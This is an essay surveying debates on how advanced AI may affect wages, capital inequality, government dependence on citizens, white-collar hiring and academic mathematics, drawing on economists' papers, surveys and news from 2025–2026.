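Some economists doubt that every bottleneck will disappear. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, in reply to Restrepo, that growth will depend more on the cost of human checking than on the cost of automation, because an economy that runs on unchecked machine work fills up with output that only looks useful. Anthropic's attack on weakened AES is consistent with this, since people took much longer to check the attack than the model took to find it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name from Hans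 Moravec's observation that seeing and moving are harder for machines than reasoning. If even one essential physical task stays beyond machines however much compute they have, the economy will still need human labour. That is a strong condition, but when compute is limited, a task that is merely very expensive to automate has the same effect.

### Who owns the machines?

Most people receive most of their income as wages. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing unless wars or strong redistribution interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past. Hammers lose value when there aren't enough workers to use them, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. If machines can replace the workers too, nothing holds down the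 returns to capital.

Saving habits would then matter a great deal. Suppose two people own equal stakes in AI companies that return 10 per cent a year. One reinvests 80 per cent of the return and the other reinvests 20 per cent. After fifty years the first is about 17 times as rich as the second. Someone with no stake could not catch up by working. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell also raised the possibility that poor countries would stop catching up with rich ones. Many of them have grown by offering cheap labour, which would no longer attract anyone.

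Trammell and Patel concluded that a global progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputed this and the claim that labour's share will fall to zero. He thought their essay conflated several issues, including how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax. Both could change the result, because a company that has to replace its chips every few years can't hand all its earnings to its owners, and if a tax on capital discourages investment, everyone who would have benefited from that investment pays part of the tax.

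Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, pointed out that after farming stopped employing most people, they found new work that others valued (Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*). This precedent is weaker than it looks, because former farm workers moved into jobs that machines couldn't do, and Trammell and Patel are asking what happens when there are no such jobs. Thompson's better objection is that it's contradictory to imagine AI dominating everything while property law stays the same. Shares in an AI company are valuable only if courts and governments are willing to enforce shareholders' rights. Mowshowitz complained in *Dos Capital* that economists arguing about AI often leave such assumptions unstated.

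### Would governments still need their people?

Governments that get their revenue from oil depend less on taxing productive citizens, and many of them neglect schools and courts. In "The Intelligence Curse", a series of essays from April 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expected AI to have a similar effect. If states get their revenue from data centres and companies use them to do their work, neither gains much from keeping people educated and healthy, or from listening to them.

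Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues had published a broader version of this argument that January in "Gradual Disempowerment". Institutions stay useful to people partly because of elections and consumer choice, and partly because they can't run without people. A government needs officials, taxpayers and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If machines replace them one group at a time, each time for a sensible reason, that protection disappears even if no AI rebels. The losses also spread, because companies that receive most of the income can buy political influence, and governments under that influence do less for people without income.

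Patel expects AIs to make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the military, government and private companies within twenty years, and in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* he asks whom they will answer to. At present, a ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. Mowshowitz reported that by December 2026 many people openly opposed handing control to AI, but many also thought that once superintelligence exists, every known alternative looks worse in some way.

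The comparison with oil also supports a milder conclusion. Norway found its oil in 1969, when it already had strong courts and elections, and the public kept control of the money. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people won the vote while states needed their labour, and that a country supporting millions of unneeded citizens might lose ground to a rival that doesn't. Nobody can test this, because no state has ever been able to do without its people. The argument also requires AI to replace nearly everyone, because as long as some essential work needs people, they can threaten to stop doing it.

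### Reasons to expect slow change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect models to keep improving quickly, but think the effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, if a drug takes four years to find and eight to test, an AI that found drugs instantly would shorten the wait by only a third. They criticise people who only point out this limit as much as people who ignore it, because the useful question is how to make testing faster.

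Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the original version of this view in April 2025, in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they meant something like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but slowly. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to rebuild their factories around them.

Jack Clark of Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about growth. In May 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen, who was often hearing forecasts of 20 or 30 per cent, that he expected AI to bring economic growth of between 3 and 5 per cent a year. Clark thought that a small part of the economy would grow extremely fast, while large parts such as health care would adopt AI slowly. If a tenth of the economy grows by 30 per cent in a year and the rest by 2 per cent, the total grows by 4.8 per cent, which is within Clark's range. But at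 those rates the fast part would be half of the economy in about nine years, so growth can't stay within that range for long unless the fast part slows down.

Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks a computer can grade and open-ended ones. They had AI agents do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They announced their views along with a new organisation that will study bottlenecks, so they have some stake in bottlenecks being important. Competition may also remove some bottlenecks. A law firm may need ten years to change its habits, but a new firm without them can win its clients sooner.

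### The missing office jobs

If AI were already replacing office workers on a large scale, employment figures should show it. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports findings from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US. By their count, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Companies have mostly reduced hiring rather than laid people off.

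The researchers said that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing suggests that AI didn't start the decline, since in April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old and could handle only very short tasks. The size of the gap also depends on the trend line. The whole gap disappears if white-collar employment would have grown about two thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 for ordinary reasons.

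A comparison between industries is more informative. In industries where companies use AI widely, the share of job postings open to beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. These industries probably hired unusually many beginners in 2021 and 2022, which would make the later figures look worse. Still, any effect of AI should appear first in the hiring of beginners, because models are best at the routine tasks that companies give to new staff. Companies that stop hiring beginners save money at first but have fewer experienced staff later.

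Employers in the World Economic Forum's latest survey expected AI to create slightly more jobs than it displaces by 2032, about 19 million against 18 million, according to IT-Online's *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (2026). They expected the number of web developers to fall by 22 per cent and the number of cashiers by 11 million. Changing occupations won't be easy for everyone, because 44 per cent of the jobs most similar to a declining job are declining too. These are guesses about the next six years, and many employers will have based theirs on AI models that are already out of date.

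Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of paying people to live without work. He would use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, because workers can demand better conditions when employers compete for them. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income or treating compute as a public resource, like land. Either policy would replace lost wages without giving workers the bargaining power Sperling wants for them.

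### How proof became something to buy

Mathematics has few of the bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe. A proof needs no clinical trial or building permit, and a computer can check it. In September 2026 OpenAI produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, by running about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, according to Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*. The agents' combined hours equal about 440 years of full-time work by one person. In October OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions. In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in about six weeks. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050 (凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026)).

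Three graduate students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), asked young mathematicians how AI was affecting them. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* collects 268 answers from graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) at nearly 60 institutions. Of those who answered the question, 69.9 per cent thought they had become less likely over the previous couple of months to stay in academic mathematics, and 9 per cent thought they had become more likely to. About 76 per cent expected AI to make permanent jobs harder to get (also reported in Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, 2026), and about as many felt less motivated to do research.

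The students didn't present this as rigorous science. They spread the survey through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. The survey also measures expectations, and people who think they are less likely to stay may still stay. On the other hand, nearly all the answers came in before the October release, and all of them came before the Riemann proof.

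One respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between a $40,000 postdoc grant and $2,000 worth of tokens. More than half of those who used AI for research didn't enjoy it, but about 17 per cent of respondents were paying $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription because they were competing for jobs with people who used AI. One feared that hiring would become a "class struggle" between those who can afford the best models and those who can't.

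The competition has also made several mathematicians reluctant to discuss unfinished work or list open problems in their papers, because anyone could give the problems to a model and publish first. Another respondent started out doing simple but tedious calculations for an older student, who then became a mentor. A model could do those calculations now, so mathematics may lose its work for beginners, as offices seem to be doing, and nobody has yet found another way to train experts.

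Mathematicians do more than prove theorems. The survey asked about "proof digestion", meaning everything between a computer's approval of a proof and a community's understanding of it, such as lectures, surveys and textbooks. There may be less of this work to do than the Riemann proof's original length suggests, since Claude had cut it from 17.4 million lines of computer code to 76,000 by the end of November (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*). One respondent couldn't imagine anyone paying for digestion on a large scale, and suspected that most of the people promoting it had permanent jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised $15 million to a fund for mathematicians (VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề vì AI*), which would pay for 375 of those postdoc grants for one year.

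Another respondent expected people's understanding of mathematics to shrink even if AI could answer every question, because universities would pay fewer people to understand the answers. The people who fund universities will decide whether that happens, however capable AI becomes. Mathematicians also teach, and colleges will need teachers as long as students enrol. The market price of finding a proof is now low, but nobody yet knows what people will pay for the rest of mathematicians' work.

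### Being good at something and being needed

Restrepo ends his paper by discussing esteem rather than income. Work has given people reason to believe that others would miss them if they stopped. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but in the world of his model it would barely be affected.

People usually reply with the example of chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat anyone alive. Yet more people play than before, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022. Spectators want to see a person find the move under pressure, so a better move from a machine is no substitute. Top players do what Restrepo calls supplementary work.

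But people don't employ chess players because they need the moves, whereas hospitals do need correct diagnoses, and most patients will accept one from a doctor or a machine, whichever is more reliable. Chess shows that people can keep enjoying a skill after machines surpass them at it, but very few of those 100 million earn a living from it. Some people also lose the enjoyment. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even if he became number one there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

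Young mathematicians are similarly divided. One was relaxed about AI because discovery had never been the main point ("I just wanted to know"). Another hoped it would end the pressure to publish constantly. A third felt insulted when several professors sent AI-generated proofs to check, because this turned a collaborator into a "machine checker". Alberto Romero, writing in The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*, thought mathematics "won't be a human pursuit much longer", though he acknowledged that students might cheer up once other parts of the work gained prestige.

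The wider public was pessimistic about AI's effect on work well before the events of 2026. In surveys that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 64 per cent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 39 per cent of AI experts. The two groups differed even more on how AI would affect the way people do their jobs, with 73 per cent of the experts but only 23 per cent of the public expecting a good effect. The experts know more about AI, but their optimism may also reflect the fact that many of them earn their living from it.

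Americans were worried about creativity as well as pay. In another Pew survey that September, 53 per cent thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16 per cent thought it would make them better. One of the mathematicians had already noticed that each time they let a model explain a difficult argument instead of struggling through it, they found the next one harder to read alone.
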